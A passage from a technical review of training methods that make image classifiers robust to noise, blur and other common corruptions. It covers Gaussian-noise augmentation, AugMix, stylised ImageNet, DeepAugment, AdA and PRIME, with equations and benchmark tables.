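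*DBLP* (2025) reports that another distilled diffusion model takes 0.2 seconds per ImageNet image, so speed need no longer rule the approach out. However, that model removes adversarial perturbations, and a method that works on those may not work on common corruptions. Gao and colleagues ran DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence against adversarial attacks, on ImageNet-C. It took 31.7 seconds per image and reduced every classifier's accuracy, from 18.7% to 16.8% for ResNet-50 and from 45.6% to 32.7% for ConvNeXt-B. DiffPure uses the same diffusion model as DDA but does not steer the redrawing towards the input or average in the prediction on the original image.

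DDA corrects each image separately, so it works on a single image and does not depend on the order in which images arrive, unlike some methods that update the classifier during use. But it learns nothing from one image to the next. *Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches, using a diffusion model to bring each image closer to the training data and updating the classifier as well. On CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, the combination beat the best method that corrects only the input by 18% on average, but the best competing method of any kind by only 1.7%. This suggests that most of the advantage on this benchmark came from updating the classifier.

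## Training on noisy and blurred images

If an engineer expects a camera to produce blurred pictures, the most direct defence is to blur some of the training pictures and keep their labels. Unlike the corrections in the previous section, this adds no computation when the classifier is in use. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, describe the simple approach of fine-tuning a network already trained on clean images, which means training it a little further on images with the expected distortions. They identify noise and blur as the most damaging distortions.

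### Training on one blur and testing on another

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) applied the recipe to VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014. They simulated three kinds of blur, each using a different kernel, a small grid of weights that sets how far each point of light spreads. The kernel is a disc for defocus, a straight line for steady motion and a random curved path for camera shake. They fine-tuned the network for only three epochs and kept a fifth of the training images sharp in both of the mixtures below. The figures are top-5 accuracies, the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

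| Test images | Original network | Sharp and defocused | Sharp and camera shake | Strong defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

The network recovered most of its lost accuracy on the blur used in training and lost almost none on sharp images. Training on either defocus or camera shake also improved accuracy on the other, and training on camera shake helped with horizontal motion too. Training on defocus, however, slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that these two blurs affect images differently, since defocus removes fine detail in every direction and horizontal motion removes it in only one. The random paths of camera shake run in many directions, which may be why training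 on it helped with more types of blur.

When trained without any sharp images (last column), the network gained 1.4 points on strong defocus compared with training on the mixture, but it could no longer recognise sharp photographs.

Training on blurred images also worked about as well as deblurring them. Vasiljevic and colleagues gave a deblurring program the exact blur kernel, which no one would know in practice, and the original network then scored 87.0% on a subset of the strongly defocused images. The network fine-tuned on mixed defocus scored 87.2% on the same images without deblurring. Deblurring took about four minutes per image. *Impact of Image Blur on Classification and Augmentation of Deep Convolutional Networks*, a later study by Lébl, Šroubek and Flusser, also found that training on blurred images restores much of the recognition rate.

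### Specialists that fail on the next distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) provided the best-known evidence against the direct method in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They compared how well networks and people sorted images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, then a patch of noise that limited further processing by the brain, and then clicked on a category. The team collected 82,880 human answers across twelve kinds of distortion.

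They then trained a specialist ResNet-50 for each distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and two kinds of noise. Each network had 16 outputs and learned from about a fifth of the ImageNet training images, starting from random weights. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, with all amounts within a fixed range equally likely. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

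The specialists beat people by a large margin on their own distortion wherever human results existed. The weakness of ordinary networks therefore can't be explained by an architecture that is unable to handle such images. But the specialist for salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to a person.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether training on a wider variety of distortions helps a network handle a new one. They trained two more networks on every condition except one, leaving out uniform noise in one case and salt-and-pepper noise in the other. Each network's training still included the other kind of noise, along with blur, contrast changes and other distortions. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight conditions they were trained on, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Guessing gives 6.25%,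 and a network trained specifically on that noise scored over 70%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmenting training data with distortions may not be enough, because a training set can't include every possible distortion. People still recognised the objects even though, apart from about ten minutes of practice, they had never seen many of these exact distortions.

### Tuned noise and unseen corruptions

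Two years later a team that shared one member with the first, Matthias Bethge, reached a much more hopeful result. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

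Here $x$ is an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, $y$ is its label, and $\delta$ is noise drawn separately for every pixel value with standard deviation $\sigma$. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network $f_\theta$ gives the correct label a low probability, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss. Rusak and colleagues added noise to only half of the images in each batch to preserve accuracy on clean images.

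They tuned $\sigma$, and the choice had a large effect. The best value was about 0.5, higher than the 0.38 of the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 types, so the full score breaks the rule against training on them. The team therefore also left out all three noise types and averaged accuracy over the other twelve, where it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. As a further check, they trained a network on speckle noise, which scales with the brightness of each pixel and is one of the four validation types. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is for a method explained below.

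| Corruption | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 58 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 58 | 59 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 | 64 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 32 | 38 | 37 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 36 | 42 | 40 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
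| Frost | 38 | 41 | 44 | 46 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 | 44 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 | 43 |
| Elastic | 45 | 47 | 50 | 49 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 | 55 |
| JPEG | 53 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| All 15 types | 39.2 | 46.4 | 49.4 | 51.1 |

Training on images with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on several corruptions other than noise, by 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression. It did not change accuracy on brightness or contrast, and slightly lowered it on fog. The corruptions on which accuracy improved mostly affect fine detail, as noise does.

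The average over 15 types still overstates the method's benefit, because about 6.3 of the 10.2 points gained come from the three noise types and 3.9 from the other twelve. The gain from training on speckle noise is even more concentrated in the noise types. All 15 types are nominally unseen for that network, yet it averages only about 44.6% on the twelve non-noise types, a gain of a little over two points.

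### Searching for the most harmful noise

Gaussian noise is a convenient choice, but nothing suggests that it is the noise a network most needs to practise on. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second, tiny network to find the most harmful noise. This generator takes random Gaussian values as input and turns them into noise, and its training rewards noise that raises the classifier's loss. The two networks have opposite goals:

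$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $p_\phi$ is the distribution of noise that the generator produces with weights $\phi$. The subscript $\epsilon$ means that the program scales the noise to a fixed overall size, so the generator cannot win simply by making the noise stronger.

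Unlike the algorithm in ordinary adversarial training, the generator doesn't take the image as input. It also works on one pixel at a time, so it can't produce shapes or streaks and can only control how often each noise value occurs. It therefore needs only 983 parameters, compared with about 25.6 million in ResNet-50. Even so, the typical amount of noise needed to change the ordinary ResNet-50's label was 16.2 for the generator's noise, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise, measured as the length of the change in pixel values.

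Adversarial noise training alternates between training the classifier and training the noise generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions of it, so that the classifier stays robust to earlier noise. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. Three times per epoch, the team also replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch, because a single generator can get stuck on one noise pattern.

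The typical amount of Gaussian noise needed to change the classifier's answer rose to 136.7, compared with 74.8 after plain Gaussian training. Accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions was only slightly higher than after plain Gaussian training, at 47.7% compared with 47.1%. These twelve contributed only about 0.5 points of the 1.7-point gain across all 15 corruption types.

A second version of the generator could also produce noise correlated across neighbouring pixels, in patches of up to three by three. It raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, probably because clumps of noise look somewhat like snowflakes, but its average accuracy over the twelve types was slightly lower, at 47.0%. Adversarial noise training is a reasonable choice when sensor noise is expected, but for unknown corruptions it offers little beyond well-tuned Gaussian noise.

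### Why the two studies disagree

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise didn't help with another. But Rusak and colleagues found that training on speckle noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, a close relative of salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 49%. Both results can be right because the experiments differed in several ways.

Rusak and colleagues point to the strength of the noise, which they describe as vastly higher in the 2018 study. That study's settings support this description. Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30% before adding noise. At the highest noise levels, salt-and-pepper noise replaced 95% of the pixels, and uniform noise shifted each pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

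A rough calculation puts the uniform noise on the same scale as ImageNet-C. Noise that ranges evenly from $-w$ to $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$. Reducing the contrast to 30% makes the picture itself weaker, so noise of a given size does as much harm as noise $1/0.3$ times as strong on a full-contrast picture. With $w=0.2$, the fifth of the eight levels, the equivalent standard deviation is

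$$\frac{0.2}{0.3\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.38,$$

which matches the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The three levels above it are equivalent to about 0.67, 1.15 and 1.73, ignoring clipping. Many of the noisy training pictures were therefore far worse than anything in the benchmark. A network that has to label such pictures may do best by learning the statistics of one particular noise in detail, and this knowledge would be useless against another. The 11 to 14% itself, however, comes from test images of intermediate strength, so extreme test images are not the whole explanation.

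The two studies also trained their networks differently. Geirhos and colleagues started from random weights and used far fewer photographs. In their networks trained on all but one type of noise, only about one in eight training images was an unaltered colour photograph. Rusak and colleagues started from a network that already recognised ImageNet's classes and left half the images in every batch free of noise. When they trained from scratch for 120 epochs instead, the result was worse than fine-tuning.

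Comparing the results of Rusak and colleagues with those of Ford and colleagues supports the view that training details matter. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 from scratch, adding noise to every image at a strength drawn at random between zero and a maximum. Average accuracy on the published ImageNet-C files rose by 3.9 points. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture with noise at a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.4, leaving half the images in each batch clean, and gained 7.9 points. Their network's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 42.0% to 60.8% on these files, even though the files' light compression had undone most of the benefit for Ford's network. The two studies used different starting weights and different noise schedules, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

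None of these studies repeated the 2018 experiment with milder noise and everything else unchanged. The later results show that training on one type of noise can help with another. They don't overturn the broader warning, since training with Gaussian noise still didn't improve performance on low-contrast images and slightly reduced it on foggy ones.

### Overfitting to one noise level

A network can overfit to the strength of the noise as well as to its type. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma=0.05$ on every image, and measured its loss at many noise levels. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose with either more or less noise, so the network did worse on cleaner images than on images with the amount of noise used in training.

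This can happen because of the geometry of Gaussian noise. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves that point by a distance very close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072, so with $\sigma=0.05$ the distance is about 2.77, and nearly every noisy copy lies between 2.6 and 2.9 from its original. The noisy training images therefore form a thin shell around each clean image, and training on them does not directly constrain the network's output for images closer to the clean one.

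Keeping half of each batch clean gives the network examples at the centre of the shell. Kireev and colleagues compared the two schemes on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which has every tenth ImageNet class, and tuned the noise strength separately for each. They trained the networks from scratch. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
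|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| Mild adversarial training | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

On ImageNet-100, training with noise on every image did slightly worse than training without noise. The best strength for that scheme was 0.001, the smallest value tried, so the noise was almost absent and clean accuracy hardly changed. Adding noise to half the images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.7 points but lowered it on clean ones by 2.8 points, a much bigger drop than Rusak and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a larger network on all of ImageNet.

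Mild adversarial training, in the table's last row, avoids the shell problem in another way. For each image, an algorithm looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most within a small distance $\varepsilon$, and the network trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum covers the whole ball around the image, so the network cannot do well at one distance and badly at smaller ones. Kireev and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting to one perturbation strength, even with no clean images in the batches.

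Adversarial training had a poor reputation against common corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary network. On fog, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8%. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier tests used networks trained to resist much larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, training with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, a common limit in work on attacks, gave 73.8% accuracy on corrupted images. Reducing the limit to 1/255, a single brightness step, gave 82.7%. The figures in the table use a limit on the total length of the change instead, which worked slightly better.

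Mild adversarial training doesn't require knowing the corruptions in advance, and on CIFAR-10 it came close to training with noise. On ImageNet-100 it gained only 0.9 points. A refined version that also perturbs the network's internal signals reached 48.8%, still far behind training with noise added to half the images. However, the noise-trained network was trained on a type of corruption that appears in the test. Adversarial training also took about 50% longer than ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

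### How many noisy images a network needs

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of corrupted training images much more finely. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur, each at three strengths. For each type and strength of corruption, they tried nine shares, from none to all, and trained ten networks at each share to average out random variation.

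Corrupting roughly 10% of the training images was enough to greatly improve accuracy on corrupted test images, and corrupting more added little. A network trained on clean images was about 25% accurate on test images with salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of their pixels. When 10 to 20% of its training images had this noise, accuracy rose to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 91 to 92%. For the strongest blur, blurring the same share of training images raised accuracy on blurred images from about 20% to over 80%. Training on large shares of more strongly blurred images, however, lowered accuracy on clean images by a reported 20% or so.

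The ten repeats make the plateau believable for this network and dataset. But Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it had trained on, at the same strength. The experiment shows how little corrupted training data a network needs to handle one corruption at one strength, but not whether a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise can handle blur, fog or a different amount of salt-and-pepper noise. The 10% figure is a guide for someone who knows the corruption in advance, but it may be too low for someone who uses noise to prepare for unknown ones.

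Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, mix clean and noisy images by epoch. They leave most epochs entirely clean and insert a fully noisy one at regular intervals, typically once every five epochs. Switching from clean to noisy images can suddenly make the weight updates much larger or smaller, so they scale the noisy updates to 0.4 times the size of the last clean ones. They report that the method takes almost no extra computation and gives better results on clean images, corrupted images and artistic renditions of objects than ordinary training does. ImageNet-C contains both kinds of noise they used, so part of the gain on that benchmark comes from corruptions seen in training.

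Wiemann and colleagues also found that the best noise for training depends on the architecture. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 gained more from impulse noise, while vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly, gained more from Gaussian noise. They argue this is because impulse noise destroys the local detail that convolutional networks rely on too heavily, while Gaussian noise reduces transformers' use of misleading large-scale patterns.

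### Choosing the strength and checking for overfitting

The best noise strength doesn't carry over between datasets. Rusak and colleagues found an optimum near 0.5 both on ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 Kireev and colleagues did best with 0.1 when half the images were noisy. An engineer therefore has to search again for each new dataset, and the result depends on the test used for the search. When Rusak and colleagues drew the strength at random from the five levels used in ImageNet-C, accuracy on Gaussian noise was 67%, compared with 58% for a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5. On the twelve non-noise types the order reversed, with 45.2% against 47.1%. Tuning on noisy images would have picked the worse network for everything else. (All five levels were below 0.5, so the difference may come from strength as much as from variety.)

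Both teams also chose their settings by accuracy on the benchmark's own corruptions, so the reported gains somewhat overstate what to expect on new ones. Kireev and colleagues got the same results when they tuned on the four validation types, but these are too similar to the test types to rule out an overestimate.

Making half of the training images clean is a sensible starting point when the corruptions are unknown. A larger clean share is reasonable when the corruption is known and clean accuracy matters most. The experiments with strong defocus and with noise on every image are both evidence against leaving clean images out, unless the noise comes from mild adversarial training. Fine-tuning an existing network is a safer start than training from scratch.

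A graph of test loss against noise strength makes it easy to see overfitting to one strength, which an average score can hide. The engineer adds noise to the test images in small steps, from zero to beyond the training strength, and checks that the loss rises steadily. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues found a bump even when half of each training batch was clean. The loss at $\sigma=0.2$ was about 1.6 times the loss at 0.45, so the network handled moderate noise worse than heavy noise. They would have missed this if they had tested only at the training strength.

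## Training on mixed, stylised and otherwise varied images

Training on Gaussian noise mainly helped with corruptions that damage fine detail, and it did not help with contrast or fog. A broader approach is to train on many kinds of alteration while keeping the test corruptions out of the training data. This could work for two reasons. A network that is rarely trained on the same alteration twice can't memorise its statistics, so it may come to rely on features that survive most alterations. Or, given enough variety, some training images may happen to look like blurred or noisy ones. The benefit should extend to corruptions nobody planned for if the first explanation is right, but only to corruptions that resemble the training images if the second is.

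### AugMix, step by step

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build altered images from simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels. For each training image $x$, the program does the following:

1. It draws three random mixing weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that are positive and add up to 1.
2. For each of three chains, it picks three operations at random and keeps the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability. Where an operation has an adjustable strength, such as the angle of a rotation, that is random too.
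3. It applies each chain to the original image and adds up the three results, pixel by pixel, using the mixing weights.
4. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the mixture with the original.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x),\qquad x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

If three chains turn a pixel with the value 0.60 into 0.20, 0.90 and 0.50, mixing the results with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives $0.10+0.27+0.10=0.47$. If the original pixel then has a weight of $m=0.4$, the final value is $0.4\times0.60+0.6\times0.47=0.522$. This is only 0.078 from the original, although two of the chains moved the pixel by 0.3 or more. Averaging allows a lot of variety without the risk that a long chain of operations will make the image unrecognisable.

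The program repeats the steps to get a second altered copy, and the network classifies all three versions. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be its class probabilities for the original and the two copies. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss for the correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three predictions disagree. With $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$ as their average,

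$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}[p_i\|M],\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.6 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.6, the three KL terms are about 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and the divergence is about 0.137. It would be zero if the predictions agreed. The label enters only through the original image, so the altered copies affect training only through the demand for consistency.

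### How much each part of AugMix contributes

AugMix cut a WideResNet's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the network with parts of the method removed.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random operations | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Random operations and mixing | 13.1 | 39.8 |
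| All three (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, random operations alone account for 9.9 points of the 15.7-point reduction in error, mixing for another 3.9 and the consistency loss for the remaining 1.9. More mixing can hurt, however. Adding Mixup, which averages two different photographs and their labels, raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Random operations alone lowered the mCE only to 76.1, so mixing and the loss seem to matter more than variety. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because the AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, while 90 is common for this architecture.

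AugMix also improved calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Averaged over four architectures, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Better calibration helps when a system passes images it classifies with low confidence to a person.

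To respect the benchmark's rule, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C from a standard list. These were contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. They also used no noise or blur. But operations with different names can have similar effects, and equalisation, which stretches contrast, stayed in the list, according to *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021). AugMix reduced the corruption error most on contrast, from 79 to 58, and next most on motion blur, from 84 to 66. The motion blur result fits the earlier finding that training on overlaid, shifted copies helps with that corruption. The resemblance between training operations and test corruptions therefore probably explains part of the benefit, but it is unlikely to explain all of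 it, since the corruption error fell by at least seven points on all 15 types.

### Searched and random policies

AugMix took its operations from AutoAugment, a 2018 method that searches for a good augmentation policy. A policy lists combinations of operations, with a probability and a strength for each. A control program proposes policies, trains a network with each, and uses the resulting accuracy on clean images as a reward for proposing better ones. Any robustness to corruption is therefore a by-product. Wang and colleagues describe the search as computationally intensive and specific to each dataset.

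Hendrycks and colleagues tested AutoAugment without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 72.7, while randomly chosen policies lowered it to 76.1. On CIFAR-10-C, random operations did better, with an error of 17.0% compared with 23.9% for AutoAugment. A policy that suits clean images can evidently be too narrow for corrupted ones. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also reports better results on ImageNet-C with AutoAugment. However, the full AutoAugment list includes contrast and brightness changes, so a score obtained with it partly measures performance on corruptions seen in training.

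TrivialAugment, which Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter published in 2021, skips the policy search. It applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at a random strength. This adds almost no computation to training, and it matched or beat searched policies in accuracy on clean images. Its usual list of operations also includes contrast and brightness, so the same caution applies to its results on ImageNet-C.

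### Stylised images and the texture-bias argument

Another approach builds on the argument by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur or scales, while people go by shape. This would explain why networks fail on corrupted images, since noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's outline fairly intact.

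Pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, can test which cue a classifier relies on. A standard ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant". Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% of cases and ResNet-50 in 22.1%.

Stylized ImageNet gives every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A style-transfer network keeps the layout of the photograph but replaces its colours and textures, so that they carry almost no information about the class. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylised version. A full ResNet-50 trained on stylised images reached 79.0% on them, and it classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time when the two conflicted.

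Results on ImageNet-C depended on how Geirhos and colleagues combined the two sets of images.

| Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 39.8 | 77.3 |
| Ordinary and stylised | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary and stylised, then ordinary only | 23.3 | 73.8 |

Joint training lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruption types, none of which appeared in training, and raised it slightly on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary photographs brought the error on clean images back down but lost more than half of the gain in mCE. Joint training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and ran for 45 epochs on twice as many images, so it took roughly twice the compute, not counting the one-time stylising of 1.3 million pictures.

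The network trained only on stylised images had the same mCE as an ordinary one, despite its strong preference for shape. This doesn't refute the theory, because the network's error on clean images was already very high. Converted back into raw error rates, the corruption errors average about 61% for both networks. Corruption therefore added about 21 points to the stylised network's error and 37 points to the ordinary network's. Even so, the stylised network did much worse on defocus blur, with a corruption error of 88.8 compared with 74.7. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network relied on sharp edges.

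*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) describes networks pre-trained on edge maps, which are line drawings that another network extracts from photographs. These networks were also biased towards shape, but they were not consistently better on corrupted images. Only training with altered styles gave a considerable improvement. The shape bias may therefore be a side effect of stylised training, and the variety of colours and textures may protect the network instead.

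Texture bias also depends on ordinary training choices. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), colour distortion, noise and blur reduce it substantially, while random cropping increases it. The same augmentations can thus produce both robustness and a preference for shape, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. The AugMix team also found that a milder form of stylisation lowered the mCE by 0.6 compared with the original recipe. This is slight evidence that removing texture is not all that matters, since the stronger version should otherwise have worked better.

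### Distorting images with damaged neural networks

Simple operations and paintings cover only the changes that someone thought to include. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which produces less predictable changes by passing images through a damaged neural network. It uses EDSR, a network that enlarges images, and CAE, one that compresses them. Either would normally return an image close to its input. DeepAugment sets some of the network's weights to zero, reverses their signs or transposes them, and also disturbs the signals passing between layers. The objects usually remain recognisable, but the colours, edges and textures change in ways that are hard to describe.

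*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the procedure in code. Before each image, the program has a 5% chance of drawing a new set of distortions, so one damaged network processes about 20 images in a row on average. Each of the two networks produces a distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies along with the clean images. The program can create the copies in advance, but they need storage and triple the number of training images.

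DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, with a clean error of 23.3%. The choice of networks seems to matter little. In a variant called Noise2Net, the program used random, untrained networks built from blocks of the form

$$\mathrm{Block}(x)=x+\varepsilon f_\Theta(x),$$

where $f_\Theta$ is a small network with random weights $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. These also provided useful training images, which suggests that the distortions don't need to imitate any physical process.

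Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to check whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real ones. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. The test is small and covers only blur, but it is direct evidence that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones. On pictures of shopfronts, DeepAugment increased error from 27.2% to 30.5% on ordinary test images and from 28.6% to 31.2% on images from an older camera system.

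DeepAugment damages its networks at random. Calian and colleagues instead search for the damage that most confuses the classifier, in a method called AdversarialAugment, or AdA. Let $c_\phi$ be an image-to-image network with weights $\phi$, and $\delta$ a change to those weights. The classifier $f_\theta$ trains on

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le\nu}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

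The limit $\nu$ applies to each layer separately. At $\nu=0.015$, which worked well on CIFAR-10, no layer's weights can move by more than 1.5% of their overall length. The program also measures the structural similarity between the original and the distorted image, and weakens the distortion if they differ too much. The method resembles the search for harmful noise in the previous section, but changing a network's weights can alter colours and shapes as well as individual pixels.

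On CIFAR-10-C, AdA with EDSR lowered the error from 29.4% to 15.5%. In the same experiments, DeepAugment reached 11.9% and AugMix, apparently without its consistency loss, reached 12.3%. On ImageNet, AdA with four image-to-image networks lowered the mCE from 82.4 to 75.0, which was better than AugMix at 77.1 but worse than DeepAugment at 73.0. Used alone, AdA's search for worst-case damage therefore did not beat the best random method on either dataset. AdA scored best when combined with the other two.

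The choice of image-to-image network mattered much more for AdA than for DeepAugment. On CIFAR-10, using CAE barely changed the error on corrupted images but cut clean accuracy from 91.2% to 75.2%. Calian and colleagues suspect that CAE blurs such small images too much.

AdA also requires a lot of computation. Every search step runs both the classifier and the image-to-image network forwards and backwards, and each training image needs ten steps on CIFAR-10 or three on ImageNet. To save time, Calian and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, so their mCE figures are not comparable with those from other papers.

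### PRIME: random filters, warps and colour curves

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaces these collections of operations and networks with three mathematical families. Let $x(r)$ be the colour of an image at position $r$.

- **Spectral:** the program applies a random filter, $x*(\delta+\omega')$. Here $*$ means that each pixel becomes a weighted sum of its neighbourhood, $\delta$ is the filter that changes nothing, and $\omega'$ is a small grid of random numbers. The result may be blurrier, sharper or otherwise altered.
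- **Spatial:** the program moves pixels along a smooth random field, $x(r+\tau'(r))$, as if the picture were printed on rubber.
- **Colour:** the program sends each colour value through a random curve, $x+\sum_n\beta_n\sin(\pi n x)$, with random coefficients $\beta_n$.

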